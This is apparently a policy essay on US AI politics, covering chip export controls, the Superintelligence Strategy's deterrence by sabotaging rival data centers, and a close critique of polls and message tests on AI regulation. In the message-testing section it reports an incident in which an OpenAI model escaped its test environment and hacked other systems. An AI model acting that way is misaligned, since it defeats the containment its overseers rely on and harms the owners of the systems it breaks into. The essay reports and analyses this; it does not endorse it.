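Scott first endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last legislator who had to approve adding them to the package. Shortly afterwards, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang said Nvidia had complied with the law. On the weekend after the hearing, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the defence bill, so the hawks had an agreement among congressional leaders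 but not yet a law.

### *Superintelligence Strategy* and the threat of sabotage

The most ambitious attempt to join security and safety arguments is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It addresses both the fear that a rival will build superintelligence first and the fear that whoever builds it will be unable to control it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund recommended the paper's three pillars, nonproliferation, competitiveness and deterrence, to the White House in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*.

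Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors through export controls, licences and location checks. Competitiveness means making more chips at home, admitting talented AI researchers from abroad, and securing supplies of drones and robots. A hawk who favours export controls could accept all these measures without having thought about the risk of losing control of AI.

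Deterrence addresses both fears. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country raced to build superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project, for example by hacking its data centers. If every government expected this, none would race, and the world would avoid both a Chinese monopoly and a hastily built machine that no one could control. The Action Fund accordingly asked for better intelligence on foreign AI projects and for offensive cyber weapons that could credibly deter the dangerous ones.

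The main objection is that nuclear deterrence works differently. A nuclear power can wait until its enemy has attacked, because a missile launch is hard to mistake and enough of its own weapons will survive to retaliate. Sabotage has to come before an AI project succeeds, but from outside, a data center training a superintelligence looks much like one running a chatbot for customers. A government would have to guess how close its rival was, and it might act too late or hit a harmless project. The fear of acting too late would give it a reason to strike early.

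Better intelligence would reduce the guesswork. But for deterrence to be mutual, China would also have to be able to watch and disable American projects, which hawks want to prevent. The better a country protects its laboratories, the less it has to fear from sabotage.

The Action Fund also suggested that the government might refocus its AI Safety Institute, which was set up to evaluate AI models, on enforcing export controls. This was a large concession for a safety group, because an institute working on chip smuggling would have less time to check whether American models are safe.

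### The case for selling American AI to the world

Others on the right, including some who also speak for national security, think the United States will win if the rest of the world depends on its technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted to sell the Chinese enough for their developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", which includes chips, data centers and models. According to Phenomenal World, Huang personally lobbied Trump with a similar argument and persuaded him to allow H20 sales. But Lutnick's remark offended Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the chips, and China's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

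The argument is stronger for other countries. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* rests on people getting used to a technology. Programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, so their programs run best on Nvidia chips, and their employers buy more of those chips. The same can happen with Chinese products. In 2025 Africa's largest smartphone company built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones, and the institute says more than 40 percent of African smartphone users now get a Chinese model by default.

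It supports two government programs that the Trump administration created in 2025. One helps groups of American companies sell complete packages of chips, data centers, models and applications abroad. The other, Pax Silica, works with more than 20 allies to secure the minerals and other materials the industry needs.

The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The institute wants strict rules to keep exports from reaching China, possibly including location checks on chips, and Feith wants America to "export confidently" to allies. They might agree on most of a policy for Kenya or India. The main disagreement is with people like Lutnick, who would also sell to China. Feith answers that Chinese companies would use American chips to improve their models and cloud services, then sell these in the countries where American companies hope to dominate. This seems right as far as it goes,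 since a country can depend on a Chinese model that runs on American chips.

The hawks have more trouble answering the objection that China can retaliate. On 29 September 2025 the administration extended its export controls to the foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Ten days later Beijing threatened to control products anywhere in the world that contained Chinese rare earths, metals needed to make chips. Investors panicked, and Washington suspended its new rule for a year. Feith wants the government to account for the status of that rule, but restoring it would expose American companies to the same threat until they found other suppliers.

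### Where security serves oversight, and where it does not

Protecting a model's weights helps almost everyone who wants to oversee AI, because someone who steals them can run the model anywhere, and its developer can't monitor, correct or shut down that copy. Yet none of the five requests in the June letter deals with stolen weights, and distillation is only a partial substitute for stealing them. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, also defends open models, whose weights anybody can download, because they let researchers examine AI and improve its safety. That is a real benefit, but a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it.

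Tracking chips would also help a government limit the training of dangerous models, because it would first have to know who had the computing power. The signers' proposal that cloud companies verify their customers' identities could serve the same purpose, if Congress applied it to American customers as well as Chinese ones. But a location check doesn't show what a chip is doing or let anyone stop it. The Action Fund recommends location checks partly because they work without kill switches. The June signers mention kill switches only as something China might hide in hardware for American data centers.

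The hawks' own reasoning should lead them to support pre-release testing. Feith told the senators that Mythos, an Anthropic model, was a warning of how powerful AI hacking might become, and that similar warnings in biology would probably follow. A government that believed this would want to know what a model could do before anyone outside the company could use it. But Feith concluded that America should not sell China advanced chips, and in the same answer he defended light regulation at home. The Action Fund went a little further and asked for stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers. Warren, who supports all three chip bills, also wants to "rein in unlimited development" of AI, so restricting chip sales to China is compatible with regulating AI at home, even if most hawks pursue only one.

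Security can also make oversight harder, because it usually requires secrecy. A laboratory that guards against Chinese spies will admit fewer outsiders, and a classified test might find a serious danger that the public never hears about. An engineer who told a reporter could face prosecution, even with the whistleblower protections proposed in the AFL-CIO's principles. Some hawks dislike official secrecy when it hides weak enforcement. Feith criticised the Commerce Department for restricting a Chinese chip factory through quiet letters instead of a public listing, and asked for a full account of who bought Blackwells through the loophole. But he was asking for oversight of the officials who license chips, not of the companies that train models.

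Military use brings the hawks into conflict with the religious leaders who want a human being to make every decision to kill. Part of the advantage AI gives an army is speed. If Chinese drones choose their targets in a second, an American officer who takes a minute to approve each strike may lose the battle. Hawks can still want reliable weapons, since an unreliable drone might attack its own side. They therefore have a strong interest in aligning AI with the commander's intentions, but much less interest in letting a company, a court or a foreign inspector interfere with those intentions.

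The same pressure applies to development. Feith wants America to "innovate aggressively at home", and the GAIN AI Act would have given American laboratories more chips for this. Whether competition with China rules out a slowdown is a separate dispute, but the hawks' argument affects even a short delay. If a company finds a month before release that its new model can design a dangerous virus, hawks have reason to want the model held back because they fear misuse, but also to want the delay kept short because they fear losing the lead.

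## What voters agree on, and how far polls can show it

Large majorities of American voters want binding rules for advanced AI and a way to shut it down. Groups that campaign for such rules have found this in their polls, and so have universities and news organisations. There is much less polling evidence on what voters would give up to get the rules, or whether white evangelicals and union members want the same ones.

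The AI Policy Institute, which researches advanced AI and polls voters about it, questioned 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 percent disagreed. In most other questions, respondents chose between two policies. They chose mandatory safety and security standards over no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and mandatory government review of advanced models before release over voluntary review by 65 percent to 22. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and the results by party.

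| Position | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| Mandatory standards, not no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory standards, not a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 64% | 69% |
| Required review, not voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 64% | 61% | 72% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, not no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% |

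The report calls the 11-point difference on export controls the widest party gap in the study, but Democrats are 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a ban over no regulation. A chart heading also puts Republican support above 65 percent for every oversight measure tested, but support is 62 percent for required review and 61 percent for government-led standards. These are still majorities, so the parties agree on the direction of policy and differ in how strongly they support it.

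Republicans' support may also depend on whose policy it is. When a question described safety tests as work the federal government was already doing with AI companies, 65 percent of Republicans were favourable, compared with 56 percent of Democrats. When the choice was between required and voluntary review, with no mention of current officials, Democrats were more favourable. The two questions also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

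The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, shortly before *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* appeared. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports as its main result that 80 percent wanted humans in charge of AI, with strong oversight, while 10 percent preferred fast, lightly regulated development. Respondents chose between two long paragraphs, which the institute's *AI Principles* (2026) prints in full. The first combined human control, honest claims about AI, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and families, privacy rights and corporate accountability. The second called for rapid progress, low barriers and narrow liability, with markets deciding what works.

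Someone worried about children using chatbots could choose the first paragraph with no opinion on monopolies, or even while disagreeing with what it said about them, so the 80 percent doesn't measure support for any single item. Respondents had also just answered five narrower pairs on the same themes, in which the declaration's side received between 69 and 77 percent. The combined paragraph did better than any of them, as one would expect if each extra item attracted a few more people, though answering the earlier questions may also have raised its share.

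Most Harris voters (89 percent) and Trump voters (73 percent) chose the first paragraph. The Future of Life Institute describes Harris voters' support for oversight as "slightly stronger", which understates the 16-point difference.

### How the alternative changes support for a ban

In the February survey, 69 percent agreed that developing superintelligence should be prohibited until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than existing systems, which would last until more research had proved such AI safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban, but 21 percent did when the alternative was mandatory standards.

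The two June figures are comparable because they come from the same survey and the ban was worded almost identically. Most of the 42-point difference is probably due to the different alternatives offered. Many voters apparently put standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 percent of them chose the ban in one but not the other. A campaigner can fairly claim that most voters prefer a ban to doing nothing, but not that they prefer a ban to regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

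The 69 and 21 percent figures can't be subtracted to show how many voters abandon prohibition when offered regulation, because the two polls asked about different bans. The February item covered only superintelligence, while the June ban covered every system more powerful than today's, including routine upgrades. A voter could consistently support banning superintelligence but prefer regulation to the broader ban. The February respondents also had no alternative policy to consider, and they answered before Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability.

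The June survey offers a closer comparison, with 82 percent agreeing that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This is close to a conditional ban, but the question didn't mention making anything illegal. The standards option in the other questions included guardrails against AI "evading human control", so people who wanted control may have thought standards would provide it. To find out how many people would insist on a ban, a pollster could describe the same ban to two random halves of a sample, offer only one half the regulatory alternative, and tell both halves the possible drawbacks of each policy.

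The AI Policy Institute did something similar with data centers. Fifty-seven percent of respondents chose a ban on new data centers in their community when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative included guardrails on the AI systems and job protections such as retraining, 38 percent chose the same ban.

Polling on preemption has a different problem. Only 16 percent of respondents would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20 percent would let states set their own rules, and 50 percent would let them regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. The AI Policy Institute combines the last two groups and reports that 70 percent want states to retain some authority. But the question doesn't distinguish people who want a federal minimum, which the unions asked Congress for, from people who would accept a single federal law replacing every state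 law, and the 50 percent could include both.

### Sampling error, and groups too small to measure

The AI Policy Institute states a margin of error of 4.2 points. For a simple random sample of 1,007 people, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,007), or about 3.1 points. The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, and 0.25 represents an evenly divided answer, which has the largest error. The stated margin is larger mainly because the institute gave some respondents more weight than others. It did this to match the electorate in gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and it also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

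Uneven weights make a sample less informative. The design effect measures this loss by squaring the ratio of the margin of error with weighting to the margin without it, (4.2 ÷ 3.1)², or about 1.85. The 1,007 respondents therefore provide about as much information as 544 equally weighted ones.

About 339 of the respondents were Republicans. If the same penalty applies to this group, they count as about 183 people, and the margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 7 points. The margin is smaller when most people agree, so it is about 5.4 points for the 83 percent of Republicans who support an off switch. Among the roughly 350 Democrats, 88 percent support one, with a margin of about 4.6 points. The margin for the difference between the parties is √(5.4² + 4.6²), or about 7 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap. True support could be anywhere from 12 points higher among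 Democrats to 2 points higher among Republicans.

The AI Policy Institute headed these results "Partisan differences are negligible". The data are consistent with that, but also with a moderate difference that the sample was too small to detect. The more important result, broad agreement across parties, is more certain because even the low end of the Republican range is about 78 percent.

By the same calculation, the 11-point gap on export controls is just outside its margin of about 9.5 points. But the institute asked more than twenty policy questions, and even if Democrats and Republicans agreed on everything, about one party gap in twenty would exceed its margin by chance. The 17-point gap on the ban is less likely to be due to chance.

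White evangelicals and union households are smaller groups than Republicans, and the institute did not ask about religion or union membership. Suppose it had asked and found 150 white evangelicals and 100 people in union households. Weighting would reduce the effective sample sizes to about 81 and 54, with margins of error of about 11 and 13 points. If 60 percent of the evangelicals and 75 percent of the people in union households supported a policy, the difference would still be within the margin of error. The AFL-CIO's pollster interviewed extra union members to reduce this problem.

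A larger sample would reduce only the error that comes from chance. The AI Policy Institute recruited from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. Weighting can correct the share of older women or Trump voters in the sample, but the institute did not weight by religion or union membership. If churchgoers who join online panels are less devout than other churchgoers, the weights will not correct the resulting bias, which the margin of error does not account for.

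A voter's party is also a poor guide to which of the groups in this debate they belong to. A Republican who wants an off switch for AI could be a Southern Baptist who believes in human dominion, a retired officer worried about sabotage, or someone whose concern comes from a film about robots. These voters may well agree on a policy for different reasons, as Sunstein describes, but a poll question about whether they support the policy can't show what those reasons are.

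### What other pollsters found

Polls not sponsored by campaign groups support the general picture. In late September, the research organisation NORC and the Associated Press interviewed 2,140 adults from NORC's randomly selected panel. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar 63 percent in February.

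About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. On this evidence, labor's main concern is far more popular than the hawks'. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to say which they would choose if protecting workers made it harder to compete with China.

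The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also uses a panel recruited by random selection. In its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), 68 percent of 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent thought it had done too much. Majorities of both Democrats (80 percent) and Republicans (58 percent) chose "too little", but the 22-point gap is much wider than those on the AI Policy Institute's most popular questions. The center publishes its design effect, which is 1.67.

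Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Civil libertarians and national-security hawks also warn mainly about what people will do with AI.

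*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, asked about benefits as well as risks and found more mixed feelings. Forty-nine percent expected AI to be very risky for society, but only 24 percent expected it to be very risky for them personally. Fifty-nine percent thought that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, yet 61 percent supported AI research. Only about a quarter agreed that creating AI was wrong whatever its benefits. So more of the public would agree with a religious conservative who objects to particular uses of AI than with one who objects to the technology itself.

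Eom and colleagues also found almost no party difference over risk, with 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans expecting AI to be very risky for society. By September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two polls worded their questions differently, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But YouGov's own polls also show a gap widening since 2023. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity has risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals, while among conservatives it has gone from 45 to 44 percent. Republicans may go on supporting safety rules but care less about them than Democrats do.

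Surveys disagree about which age group worries most about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. In Wisconsin's survey, people aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to consider AI very risky for society, and those over 65 the least likely. Annenberg's youngest group was also more pessimistic than its oldest about AI's effect on the country. All three results could be right, because each pollster asked a different question and the institute interviewed only likely voters. But a campaign that relied on one survey could focus on the wrong age group.

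### Making people choose between packages

A conjoint experiment reduces the influence of wording by asking people to choose between whole policy packages. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed such packages to 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Each package randomly combined three features: its purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and whether the rules would be national or international. Each person compared nine pairs, three each on AI at work, in policing and in warfare.

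A respondent might have to choose between national safety rules written by technology firms and international innovation rules written by governments. If she wants both safety and government control, she has to decide which matters more, rather than simply agree with an attractive statement. Because the features of the rules vary at random, the researchers can measure how much each one affects the choice.

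Across all seven countries, the purpose of regulation mattered most. A package aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other factors. Americans had one of the stronger preferences for safety. They also preferred government to technology firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. In the pooled results, left-right ideology did not affect which kind of regulation people wanted. Party could still matter in the United States, because the researchers measured ideology by views on equality, ownership and the role of government rather than by party.

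The 12 points slightly understate the preference, because both packages had the same purpose in about 43 percent of the pairs. When the purposes differed, the safety package must have won about 60 percent of the time, which is a clear preference but much weaker than 78 percent to 8. The two results are not directly comparable, because the experiment compared forms of regulation with each other, while the AI Policy Institute's losing option was no regulation. People gave even the less popular features average ratings above the midpoint, so they seem surer that they want regulation than about how it should be designed.

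The experiment also shows how careless survey answers can be. Respondents chose the first package on the screen 55.8 percent of the time, so its position mattered almost as much as whether it promised safety or innovation. Random assignment kept this from distorting the results, but a poll that always showed the same option first would overstate support for that option. If the Future of Life Institute presented its pairs in the order it printed them, the declaration's side came first in all six.

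Lundgren and Tallberg also tested attention by asking respondents to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. About 44 percent of the Americans failed. Excluding everyone who failed made the preferences slightly stronger, which suggests that inattention mostly added noise. The experiment's limits include that it gave no price for any package and did not mention losing control of AI or competing with China.

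### Sponsors and the habit of agreeing

The two surveys by advocates have different weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute was testing principles it already supported, and it reported the results as "a clear mandate". The AI Policy Institute also designed its own questionnaire, but it published the full wording and offered evidence for its methods. In 2023 it commissioned the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. This is a useful check on the panel of respondents, but it can't show whether the questions skewed the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

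The institute says its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", and several do. For example, 71 percent supported requiring safety tests even when told that the tests could slow innovation and give the government too much control. But the best-known result, 78 percent to 8, comes from a question in which the option for standards mentions preventing bioweapons but no drawbacks. The question on required and voluntary review also omits the objections. Support was between 59 and 71 percent on the questions that included arguments against oversight, and that range is probably a better guide to how these policies would do in a public debate.

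The institute's three highest figures for keeping AI under control, from 82 to 86 percent, all come from questions asking people to agree or disagree with a statement. This format can inflate support because respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content, a habit known as acquiescence bias. One of the statements combines a warning that there is a serious risk of losing control with a proposal that Congress address it, so anyone who wants Congress to act has to accept the warning as well. A pollster could measure the bias by giving half the sample a statement against off switches and counting how many agree.

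The Future of Life Institute asked people to rate more than thirty principles, nearly all worded so that agreement meant supporting the declaration. Early in the list, only 1 percent strongly disagreed that humans should be able to override AI systems. Later, 8 percent strongly disagreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Some of those respondents were probably tired, confused or clicking at random, since it is hard to believe that one voter in twelve holds that view. Such careless answers can lower support as well as raise it, so the errors in a long poll don't all favour its sponsor.

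Agreement on an off switch also covers very different policies. The AI Policy Institute did not specify a mechanism or who would control the switch. It acknowledges that control could mean restricting access to computing hardware, disabling a model already in use, or cutting the power to a data center. A civil libertarian and a hawk who disagree about who should control the switch could both be among the 86 percent.

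### Whether people vote on it

A politician can ignore a policy that 86 percent support if none of them will vote against her over it. Political scientists use the term salience for how much an issue affects people's decisions. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether AI would become a more important political issue, 74 percent expected it to. That question is related to salience but doesn't measure it directly, because voters can expect an issue to matter to the country and still choose candidates based on taxes or abortion.

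Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) offers more direct evidence. In September, 71 percent of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. But the poll still asked about AI separately from everything else on the ballot. A conjoint experiment with candidates instead of regulations could vary their party and their positions on abortion and AI, then measure how many votes the AI position moved.

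Even people who care about AI may not know whom to vote for. Labow reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither party. They may also doubt that anyone can enforce the rules they want. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

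Data centers may be an exception. Annenberg interviewed most of the same people in the spring and summer of 2026. Over those four months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, a change within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 49 to 61 percent, and strong opposition from 31 to 44. According to Ortutay and Sanders, data centers had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections. A proposed data center is easier to campaign against than the loss of control of AI because it has a location, a developer and a local official who can refuse permission. Candidates who win votes by opposing data centers will not necessarily support pre-release testing, and the building trades, which want the construction jobs, may oppose those candidates.

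## Which warnings persuade which voters

A campaign for pre-release testing could give churches, unions and retired officers each a different warning. A single message would be simpler, and no audience could discover that another had been told something different. Researchers have mostly compared conservatives with liberals, rather than churchgoers with union members. Warnings about jobs and children seem to persuade both conservatives and liberals. The two groups differ more over whose warnings they believe and what worries them about regulation.

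### Three ways to test a message

In a ranking exercise, people pick the messages they find most and least compelling. The results show which messages they prefer, but not whether any message changed their minds, because one message will rank first even if none of them persuades anyone.

In a dial test, a small group listens to a script, and each person turns a dial up or down to show how much they like what they hear. A researcher can find the sentence where conservatives lost interest. But everyone hears the script, so the researcher can't know what the group would have thought without it.

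Of the three methods, only a randomised experiment shows whether a message causes a difference in people's answers. A computer randomly assigns some people to read one message and others to read a different one, or none. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in every other way, so a difference in their later answers is probably due to the message.

Surveying the same people before and after a message is a poor substitute for comparing similar audiences that hear different messages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if AI development went unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent after the talk, and people who knew least about the subject moved most. The talk probably persuaded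 them, but they had chosen to attend, some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, and nobody surveyed a similar audience that heard a different talk.

### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages each and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

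Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from message to message. Existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the weakest theme in every group.

Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which fits the hawks' concerns, and warnings about inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss differences by age, sex, parenthood and vote, but not by religion or union membership.

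A theme's score also depends on how well its three messages were written. One message, about a chatbot therapist who made a user doubt reality, scored so badly that it lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. A better warning about extinction might also have scored higher, although the researchers found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

The authors work for advocacy organisations, including the Seismic Foundation, and recommend a strategy that such organisations could carry out. However, they don't seem to have wanted warnings about existential risk to prove less persuasive, since they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

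They say it does poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. A more ordinary reason may be that people think other priorities matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that this was the most common reason, given by 36 percent, among Americans who rejected a statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

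People who accept the danger also put other issues first. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Convincing more people of the danger might therefore produce few new activists.

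Warnings about jobs may have a similar weakness. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Unions could help because they already treat job loss as something to bargain over.

A message about jobs can also help one party more than it helps a policy. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 videos and finds that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its printed example claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) says has no credible basis. The experiments therefore don't show how well a more honest warning would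 work. A message chosen because it increases support for Democrats is also of little use to anyone who needs Republican votes for a testing law.

### Who gives the warning

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women. The script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to possible catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

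The July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now found the danger plausible.

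This makes sense, because an incident can persuade people who don't trust an executive's warning. But Engagious changed other parts of the script too, which may account for some of the improvement. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The firm also doesn't report how many people took part. A randomised experiment could settle the matter cheaply by giving half the audience a script with the executives' warnings and the other half the same script with the incident instead.

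The claim that AI is dehumanising was slightly more persuasive to liberals than to conservatives. Religious conservatives' main complaint about AI is similar, so they may find a sympathetic audience outside their own churches.

The July participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- mandatory incident reports
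- a kill switch for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

This is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes.

Conservatives and liberals differed more in their doubts about regulation than in the policies they wanted. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly. Conservatives also worried more about China, and some conservative men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A campaign might therefore use the same warning with both groups, but offer conservatives a narrow rule and a plan for China, and offer liberals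 some assurance about enforcement.

In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, an Institute for Family Studies survey, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans five quotations about AI in random order, without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Thirty-eight percent agreed with Sam Altman's hopes for scientific progress, and 35 percent agreed with David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who called for clearing away red tape. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who called the development of AI a moral obligation, had the least support at 32 percent, and almost as many people disagreed with him.

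The pope leads partly because agreeing with his sentence commits voters to so little. Hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, and a voter can agree with him while opposing every law on AI. Hawley made a much harsher accusation, so his 44 percent may be more impressive. None of the five quotations was about losing control of AI.

Removing the names also removed voters' reactions to the speaker, which matter in a real campaign. According to PRRI, white evangelicals like Pope Leo much less than white Catholics do, and some might reject a sentence they had just agreed with if they learned it was his. A researcher could test this by randomly attributing the same sentence to the pope, to an evangelical pastor or to nobody.

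### From opinion to action

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether a warning about jobs changes what people want. In October and November 2024, they ran a preregistered experiment (they publicly recorded their plan before collecting data) with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an imaginary politician, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions from AI and automation, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced statement combined the two.

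In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country, which is the strongest evidence that left and right can respond to the same argument about jobs.

But the pessimistic statement did not significantly change people's willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by 3 and 3.5 points. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore too broad.

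Almost 43 percent of the sample said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3 percent did when the survey offered a link at the end. This gap is a reason for caution about the ranking exercise, in which people judged what would make them act but did not have to act.

When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, they no longer found any difference in policy preferences between those who had read the various statements. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen, which gave people much else in politics to think about. A campaign would presumably have to repeat its message many times.

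The experiment also helps explain why AI had not divided voters as immigration has. Statements mainly influenced people who had started with the opposite view. The pessimistic statement, for example, brought the two sides closer together by raising concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues argue that a populist party gains little by taking an extreme position when most voters are in the middle, and that no party can easily pick a side before it knows who will win and lose from AI. Their explanation may be out of date in the United States, because YouGov has since found liberals growing more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity.

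Protecting children may be a safer issue for a politician. Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and AI policy of an imaginary candidate and asked people whether the policy would make them more or less likely to vote for her. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured a candidate who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. People are bad at predicting their own votes, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge, but random assignment makes the comparison between policies fair. They did not test a candidate who promised to prevent loss of control of AI.

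### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics of AI safety campaigns say that talk of extinction distracts from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. If they are right, unions and civil libertarians would harm their own causes by joining such campaigns.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American, between February and June 2024. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone.

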